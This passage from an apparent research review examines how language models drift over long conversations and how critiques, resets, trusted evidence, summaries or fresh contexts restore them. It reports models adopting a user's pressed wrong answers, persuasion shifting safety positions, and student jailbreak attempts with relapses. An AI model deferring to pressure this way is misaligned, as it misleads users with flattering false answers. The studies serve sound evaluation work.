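The order of the questions is a bigger problem. A model may refuse two similar requests because both are harmful, regardless of what it did before. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the mean trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that history has less influence in an incoherent conversation, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions. A better test held the question fixed and compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers after each kind of preceding turn. The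 staying probabilities from that test add up to 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer, far below the values in the table, though the two sycophancy sets still reach 1.20 and 1.13. Some carryover is therefore real, but much of the apparent persistence of refusals probably comes from the similarity between neighbouring questions.

Carryover can also help a correction last. When the user was wrong but confident and the model resisted, it resisted again in its next answer 89% of the time. If a critique gets the model to give one correct answer, the next is more likely to be correct too.

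The influence of any one turn should also fade quickly. In a chain of this kind, it is multiplied by (trace − 1) with each turn, so at the average trace it falls to 31% after one turn and about 10% after two. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back had some additional effect, but much less than the latest turn. If carryover is the main obstacle to recovery, then recovery depends on the last few turns before the critique, not on the length of the drift.

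### Incomplete rotation

Simhi and colleagues looked for the same carryover in the activations. They averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6° to 14° for false answers and 34° to 67° for refusals. When a model started or stopped showing the behaviour, its activations rotated by only 77% of this angle on average. If the two averages are 40° apart, the activations turn about 31° and end up about 9° short of the average for the new state.

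The strength of the carryover doesn't explain how incomplete the rotation is, although carryover does resemble partial recovery: the answer changes while the activations keep some trace of the earlier state. The rotation was least complete on TriviaQA, at about half of the full angle, where the trace was only 1.12. It reached 94% on SORRY-Bench, where the trace was 1.57. The rotation can also be incomplete without any carryover from the previous turn. A model probably switches its answer most often on borderline questions, and the activations for those may lie between the two averages anyway.

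Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle between the states correlated with the trace at 0.78. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a wide separation makes it hard for the model to leave its current state. However, the points cluster by type of behaviour, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between refusals and everything else. Shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the carryover but barely changed the angles, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in its current state. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

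### Earlier turns as evidence

A different explanation treats the context as evidence about what sort of answer should come next. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with answers that all fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They describe the result with log odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Log odds of 0 mean 50%, and negative values mean less. After N examples,

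log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, which is negative for a persona the model normally avoids, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. Steering adds a constant to the log odds, so it has the same effect as changing b.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities on data that Bigelow and colleagues held out from the fit. It did about as well on three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The formula also explains why drift can seem sudden, because even when the log odds rise steadily, the probability stays near zero until the log odds approach 0 and then climbs fast.

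As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a conversation about chakras the hypothesis "this calls for a mystic's answers" starts with log odds of −4, with γ = 2 and α = 0.5. After N turns the log odds are −4 + 2√N. The first turn adds 2.0 and the tenth adds only 0.3. The hypothesis reaches a probability of 50% after four turns and 91% after ten, when its log odds are +2.3.

Now add a critique turn that subtracts 1.5. This outweighs the last four turns, which together added 1.4, but it is only about a quarter of the 6.3 that all ten added. The log odds fall to +0.8, and the mystic's answers are still the more likely ones, at 70%. The same critique has very different results after shorter and longer conversations:

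| Drifted turns | Probability of a mystic's answer before the critique | After the critique |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 26% |
| 10 | 91% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% |

The weak point of the example is the value assigned to the critique. All of the persona examples pointed the same way, so Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether a contrary turn subtracts evidence this way. If the critique counted as an ordinary eleventh turn in the other direction, it would subtract only 0.3 and have little effect. The real critique moved the chakra margin substantially, so on this account it must have been much stronger evidence than a normal turn. That is plausible for a message that disowns many earlier answers at once. The account also allows for only two hypotheses, but a model that stops answering as a mystic doesn't have to return to its usual way of answering.

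Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found large shifts in bigger models and more natural settings. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts, without any debate.

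Geng and colleagues also varied the length of one-sided persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated positions shifted early and then levelled off, as expected if each turn adds less than the last. But their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. A critique might therefore restore a model's stated positions more fully than its actions.

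In another test, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. The model seems to respond to the general character of the text as well as to its particular claims. If so, a critique could correct every false statement about chakras and still leave plenty of evidence that the conversation is mystical. The result is not conclusive because a computed similarity score selected the relevant sentences and may have missed some that were important to the argument. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and did not test whether they fade or whether later messages can reverse them.

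*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports that recovery improved as pressure turns were removed but was complete only once all of them were gone, which fits accumulation.

### A limit on what prompting can change

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, prove an upper limit on recovery through prompts alone. They study agents, which are language models combined with software that gives them memory, tools and settings. They describe an agent's identity as a list of ingredients, such as an instruction in the context, a memory entry or a permission, each of which is either on or off.

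Let D be the set of ingredients that differ between the intended state and the drifted one, and let P be the set of ingredients that a prompt can change. Recovery R is the share of the mismatch that the corrections remove, much like the recovered share of a factuality margin. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

R ≤ (number of ingredients in both P and D) / (number of ingredients in D)

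Suppose an agent has drifted in five ways. Its role, tone and current goal have changed in its context, a memory file contains a false entry, and someone has switched off a safety setting. No chat message can change the memory file or the setting, so the agent can recover from at most three of the five faults, or 60%, however many critiques follow and even if it describes all five correctly.

The result depends on the assumption that prompts can't change anything outside P, from which the limit follows by counting. Perrier and Bennett report no experiments, so the theorem doesn't show which ingredients belong in P for any real agent. It is most useful as a warning about systems with memory, where a critique in the chat may not change the file that causes the error to recur the next day.

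Applying the theorem to activations would take more work, because no part of the activations for a later question is obviously impossible for a prompt to change. One could count the continued presence of the earlier answers as an ingredient outside P. But that doesn't show how much those answers affect the next one, which an explanation of partial recovery has to show.

### Drift that levels off

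Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a bounded level in long conversations rather than steadily worsening, and that short reminders can lower that level. They measured drift at each turn as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user pushed for something more casual. In another, the model played a customer who was shopping or booking a flight.

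The conversations lasted eight to ten turns, and the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another model's ratings of how well the replies fit the goal rose by 16% to 27%. In some runs the divergence began rising again after a reminder.

To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues propose a restoring force. They fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

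change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall after it has been high, and the average change is zero when divergence equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

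A negative b is weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence were pure noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of −1. The value for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders is −2.44. When b is below −2, swings grow from turn to turn, so 17.6 is not a stable level in the fitted model.

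The baseline, GPT-4.1, received the same conversation as the model under test, so the comparison would miss any drift the two shared. Some of the divergence must also come from differences between the two models that were present from the first turn. The experiments support only the narrower claims that the models did not move steadily further from GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns and that reminders helped modestly in the customer task.

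Levelling off would not contradict the evidence account either. In the invented example, ten more turns of drift raise the probability of a mystic's answer only from 91% to 99%, so the answers would look almost the same even though the log odds more than double. The difference appears only when someone tries to correct the model. The same critique lowers the probability from 91% to 70% before the extra turns, but only from 99% to 97% after them.

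### A test that would separate the explanations

None of the studies behind these four explanations tested a critique turn. Simhi and colleagues followed ordinary answers, Bigelow and colleagues used examples that all agreed, Geng and colleagues stopped once the shift had happened, and Perrier and Bennett ran no experiment. Dongre and colleagues used reminders that restated a goal but didn't ask the model to find fault with anything. The explanations lead to different predictions when applied to a critique.

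| Explanation | Same critique after 20 drifted turns instead of 10 | A second critique | Several neutral turns on another subject after the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | Almost the same recovery | Little further gain | The gap shrinks |
| Accumulated evidence | Less recovery | Further gain | Little change |
| Limit on prompting | Same limit, if the same things have changed | No gain beyond the limit | No change |
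| Bounded drift | Almost the same recovery, if drift had levelled off | Further gain while the reminders continue | Drift moves to the level of the new conversation |

The length of the drift is the most useful thing to vary. Researchers could take a long version of the chakras script, cut different numbers of turns from the start, and add the same critique to each version. Keeping the last few turns the same would hold recent carryover constant, and the critique should cite examples only from those turns so that it always makes sense. If accumulated evidence causes the gap, the recovered share should fall as the conversation gets longer, even among versions that had drifted equally far before the critique. If the share stays the same, carryover and bounded drift become more likely explanations.

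Repeating the critique in different words would then help show whether prompting has a limit. If recovery stopped at the same point after two, three and four critiques, that would suggest there is something critiques can't correct. If recovery kept improving, that would be evidence against a limit at that point. More than one explanation could apply, though. An agent could have both a false entry in its memory and a conversation long enough to outweigh the critique. Recovery would then shrink as the conversation got longer, and would still be incomplete after any number of critiques.

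## Choosing between a critique, new evidence and removing the history

Someone whose conversation has drifted can add something to it, such as a critique, a reminder or a source, or change what the model reads by trimming the conversation, summarising it or starting again. Anyone who runs the model themselves can also intervene in its activations, for example by activation capping. Shnaidman (September 2026) compared nine repairs on the same questions and models. None of them is a written critique, so evidence on how a critique compares has to come from other experiments.

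### A user who presses a wrong answer and then withdraws it

Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many academic subjects. This gives 14 pairs of model and question set.

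Shnaidman picked one wrong option at random for each question in advance. A scripted user argued for that option over three turns, starting with "I think the answer might be" and ending with "The correct answer is definitely", and the model answered after each turn. In the simplest repair, the user then told the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge.

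The main measure is the probability that the model gives to the wrong option. Hysteresis is a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause, and the *hysteresis gap* is the part of the user's influence that outlasts the repair:

hysteresis gap = P(wrong option after the repair) − P(same option in a clean context)

A gap of zero means that the option is no more attractive to the model than if nobody had argued for it.

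Mistral 7B had one of the largest gaps. On MMLU-Pro, it gave the wrong option a probability of 0.091 in a clean context, 0.915 after the pressure and 0.750 after the reset request. The gap is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659, and the recovered share is (0.915 − 0.750) / (0.915 − 0.091), or 20%. After the reset, Mistral still chose the user's wrong answer on 82% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 80% of those it had answered correctly in a clean context.

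The same request worked much better on TruthfulQA, where the probability for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.096 to 0.926 and then fell back to 0.107. On MMLU-Pro, the same model's starting and final probabilities differed by 0.262. All seven models had larger gaps on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, perhaps because they had fewer correct answers to return to.

### How often each repair restored the clean context

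| Repair | What the model still sees of the conversation | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to reset and ignore the preference | Everything | 2 |
| User's retraction ("I was wrong earlier") | Everything | 2 |
| System message warning about unsupported claims | Everything | 2 |
| Request to verify the answer internally | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A note that someone discussed the options | 11 |
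| Factual reconstruction | A note that user claims don't count as evidence | 12 |
| Truncation | Nothing except the final reset request | 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 |

A pair counts as recovered only if it meets five conditions. The gap must be within 0.025 of zero, accuracy may be at most one percentage point below its clean value, and similar limits apply to the probability of the right answer and to two measures of how decided the model is. These thresholds are strict enough that Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA still failed after a reset brought it from 0.933 to 0.113, close to its clean value of 0.076. The low counts therefore don't mean that the requests had no effect. The ranking doesn't depend much on the thresholds, because a looser rule changed only the three counts of 2, raising each to 3.

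The count for an ordinary reset may be slightly too high. According to the published gaps and accuracies, at most one pair can have met the conditions as written. A second pair qualifies only if overshooting counts as recovery, because Llama 3.1 8B ended up giving the wrong option less probability than it did in a clean context.

The table shows that these models rarely returned to their clean-context answers when the only repair was an instruction added to the old conversation. The high counts are less informative. The deletion prompt is word for word the same as the clean one, so 14 out of 14 was certain. The neutral summary and the factual reconstruction contain none of the user's claims or the model's answers, so they are closer to deletion plus a note than to an ordinary summary.

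Removing only part of the history left most of the gap in place. On five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most forceful turn, 0.278 without the two most forceful turns, and 0.001 without any of the three. One mild suggestion and the model's reply to it were therefore enough to keep 60% of the gap. Shnaidman can't separate the effect of the user's claim from that of the model's own answer, because the history contained both.

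The results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions under scripted pressure. Shnaidman also tested open-ended questions and found weaker effects that varied more between models.

### Why self-verification is not a full critique

In the verification request, Shnaidman told the model to "internally verify which option is factually correct" and reply with a letter. He scored the probability of that letter immediately after the request, so the model had no chance to write out a check. In a critique turn, the model writes its findings into the context, where they can influence later answers. If the findings include the right answer, the effect could be much larger, as it was in Tran's trivia experiments.

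A written critique can also make an error more likely by repeating it. In one of Shnaidman's control conditions, nobody argued for the wrong option, but a sentence in the context called it unsupported or incorrect. That sentence alone raised the option's probability by 0.072 after a reset. A critique should therefore state the correct fact and avoid quoting the false one where possible. Three recoveries out of 14 is weak evidence about written critiques in either direction.

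*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) provides a closer test with a method called AC3. A separate language model first uses only the user's messages to work out what the user wants. It then lists what the assistant's earlier replies got right and wrong. AC3 can append this analysis to the conversation, like a critique turn, or use it to build a new context without the old replies.

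The main test splits a problem into pieces that the user reveals one at a time. Models tend to guess too early and then stick to the guess. The table gives average accuracy over four kinds of task, on problems chosen for their difficulty.

| Context for the final answer | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.4% | 51.3% | 60.4% |
| Full history with the analysis appended | 77.0% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
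| New context built from the analysis | 77.2% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| User's messages only, no analysis | 74.5% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

Appending the analysis worked almost as well as removing the old replies. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shnaidman's results, because a reset request only tells the model to disregard something, whereas the analysis restates the task and identifies which parts of the earlier work are wrong. On mathematics, 47% of the analyses also contained the answer, and the gain from rebuilding disappeared when they didn't. On code and database questions, almost none contained the answer, but the gain remained.

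AC3's analyst works out the user's request without seeing the old replies, but a model writing an ordinary critique turn has already read them. When the analyst could see those replies, accuracy with GPT-5-mini fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on code. Both results were worse than leaving the history untouched, which gave 60% and 16%. Telling the analyst to rely only on the user's requirements didn't close the gap. These are single runs on small sets of problems, but they suggest that a model reviewing its own drifted conversation may repeat the same misunderstanding in its critique. A fresh-context review that still includes the old replies could have the same problem.

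### Adding evidence without removing anything

In the ninth repair, Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added a block of text labelled as trusted evidence. Average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. The models followed the user's wrong answer 4.3% of the time instead of 41.2%.

Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, the seven models averaged about 37% in a clean context, with no drift, and 90% with the evidence, so the evidence was supplying answers rather than restoring the models' own judgement. The experiment shows that an old conversation doesn't stop a model from using a correct source placed after it. It doesn't show that the source would help with later questions it doesn't cover, so a user who repairs a conversation this way should test related facts separately.

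### Leaving out the model's earlier replies

Another option is to keep the user's messages and remove only the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations with three open-weight models and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 judged whether each new reply was as good as one written with the full history. The table gives the number of models whose replies were better, statistically indistinguishable or only slightly worse.

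| What remains of the history | Comparable quality | Comparable focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages and placeholders for replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

About 36% of the users' follow-up messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation, so removing old replies does little harm in those cases. It does much more harm when a user writes "The second one is not working" about a reference the model supplied, because that reference is no longer in the model's context.

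Old replies can also mislead the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and flagged 104 of them (14.3%) for carrying over an error or an unwanted habit from an earlier reply. The flagged replies came from 59 of 150 conversations. In one example, a user asked to switch from one data-analysis method to another, and the model's new code kept a setting from the old method.

To test whether the length of the context caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. None of the 96 cases in the three most common categories remained. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. But the drop to zero is less striking than it seems, because nothing could carry over from the old replies once they were removed, and generating the flagged replies again would have removed some errors by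 chance.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, compared Qwen3-8B's predictions in multi-turn conversations with those it made when the user gave the whole task in one message. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, its predictions moved closer to the one-message predictions. They also trained the model to match its one-message predictions after a long exchange, which raised its accuracy on multi-turn mathematics from 65.9% to 82.5% without changing its accuracy on single messages. This reduces the need for later repairs, but only people who can train the model can do it.

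Omission fails completely when the removed messages contain something the task needs. The AC3 experiments included a simulated telephone-support agent that ran diagnostic checks. With its earlier messages removed, the agent solved none of the problems, because it could no longer see the results and kept repeating the checks. The three models solved 68% to 79% of the problems with the full history, 58% to 72% with a rebuilt context, and 47% to 58% with the analysis appended. These sessions probably had little drift to repair, so the interventions mostly hindered the models.

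Summaries preserve more of the conversation, but a faithful summary also preserves its mistakes. On a set of 107 database problems, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1% with the full history and 75.7% after AC3 had rebuilt the context. With a summariser instructed to preserve the content, it scored 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another. The summariser flagged no errors in 340 summaries. One-sentence summaries gave better results, possibly because they leave out most of the detail, including errors.

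Rebuilding a conversation can instead lose too much. Of the 66 passages from real replies checked in the AC3 study, only 5 survived in the new context. Anyone who rebuilds a conversation has to copy across the parts they want to keep.

### Short reminders and targeted corrections

Starting again in a long working session may lose hours of accumulated context. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tried inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. They studied coding assistants that normally disclaim personal preferences but may name a favourite programming language after a long session. A judge model rated how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, from 0 to 3. After a session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than after filler text of the same length.

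The anchor reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gives an example reply consisting of a single command. It raised nearly every model's ratings almost to the maximum, and Ding and colleagues detected no decay over the stretches they tested. However, the reminder reveals the expected answer to questions such as what kind of code the model finds most beautiful.

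A placebo test also suggests that much of the benefit isn't specific to the persona. The anchor raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four output formats it hadn't demonstrated, but an exchange with the same structure and no persona reminder did just as well. Almost any short break with clear instructions may be enough to restore formatting.

Automatic summaries didn't have this effect. Across 169 occasions when a coding tool condensed its own history, the drift score changed by only 0.03 on average. A user therefore can't assume that the tool's summary has repaired a drifted session.

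*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared general reminders with specific ones. Four models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, and drift meant losing this role. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54.

| Message inserted during the conversation | Average rating, start | Average rating, end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
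|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description of the persona | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction naming the behaviours to correct | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The specific instruction was clearly the most effective, but the model that wrote it had access to the judges' item-by-item ratings, and the same kind of rating then measured success. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tailoring the instruction to the test. Waiting for drift to appear before sending a message was no better overall than sending messages on a fixed schedule.

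None of the messages stopped the drift. When the two kinds of fixed message were sent on a schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points in the intervals without a message and hardly at all in the intervals with one. Leins and colleagues removed each message from the context after the next reply, which may partly explain why ratings fell again. A critique stays in the conversation, so its effect could last longer.

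These results favour a critique request that names particular faults over one that asks the model to be more careful. The evidence is indirect because the experiment kept a model in a role, while a critique usually has to bring the model out of one.

### Whether the recovery lasts

A model may give a good answer right after a repair and then relapse. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) distinguish *temporary recovery*, which ends in a new failure, from *absolute recovery*, which lasts until the end of the conversation. They studied 597 conversations in which students tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model give unsafe answers. An automatic classifier found unsafe answers in 202 of the conversations, and at least one recovery in 87 of those. Recoveries lasted 3.7 turns on average, or 2.3 according to a second classifier.

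These durations are rough because the classifiers agreed with human labels on only 77% and 70% of conversations, and the students often kept attacking after a recovery. A recovery may also count as "absolute" only because the user stopped before a relapse. It is more informative to report how many turns a recovery lasted and what the user asked during them.

A model can also sound as if it has recovered when it hasn't. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that began referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied Paul's system prompt at the start of the session but left it out on later turns. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed. In 13 of those 37, the agent returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted it.

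In a further experiment, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the system prompt. Fraile Navarro had revised the coding scheme behind these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar counts of 0 out of 18 and 15 out of 17. Restoring the system prompt brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

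This example involves one model with one persona, and a missing system prompt is an unusual cause of drift. But the user's correction addressed only whether the agent could hear the user, so the return to normal conversation was little evidence of what identity the agent had adopted. A test of recovery should include questions that the correction didn't address. If the model can act as well as talk, the test should also include a small task, because Geng and colleagues found that actions and stated positions shift differently.

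### A decision procedure

The steps below start with the best-supported repairs and end with those that rely more on guesswork. "Evidence" means an experiment tested the step or something very close to it, while "inference" means the step extends a result to conditions nobody has tested.

| Step | How to tell that it worked | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the standing instructions are still in the context, and restore any that are missing. | The model follows them when a question doesn't mention them. | Evidence, from one model and one persona |
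| 2. If the next question makes sense alone, ask it in a new conversation. | The new conversation contains everything the question needs. It is already a clean context. | Evidence, mainly from small models and multiple-choice questions |
| 3. If the question depends only on the user's messages, combine them into one complete request and start again. | The answer meets every requirement in the original messages. | Evidence, from problems split over several turns |
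| 4. If it depends on earlier replies or tool results, check those parts and copy them into a new conversation. | The model uses the copied facts correctly, and its other answers match the clean context. | Inference. Experiments show how omission and faithful summaries fail, but none tested copying by hand. |
| 5. If the history has to stay, add a reliable source for the disputed point. | The model answers that point correctly. Test related facts separately. | Evidence for the point itself, from material based on an answer key. Inference for agents in the middle of a task |
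| 6. If no source is available, ask for a critique of specific claims, with correct facts in place of the false ones. | Answers improve on questions that the critique didn't cover. | Mostly inference, from the appended analyses and the partial recovery in the chakras experiment |
| 7. If the problem is tone, format or role, name the exact behaviour to change, and repeat the instruction if it returns. | The behaviour stays corrected when the latest message doesn't mention it. | Evidence that specific instructions beat general ones. Inference about how often to repeat them |
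| 8. After any repair that keeps the history, test again several turns later with ordinary questions. If the drift has returned, go back to step 2. | The answers still match those from a clean context. | Evidence that recoveries can lapse. Inference that starting again is then better than a second critique |
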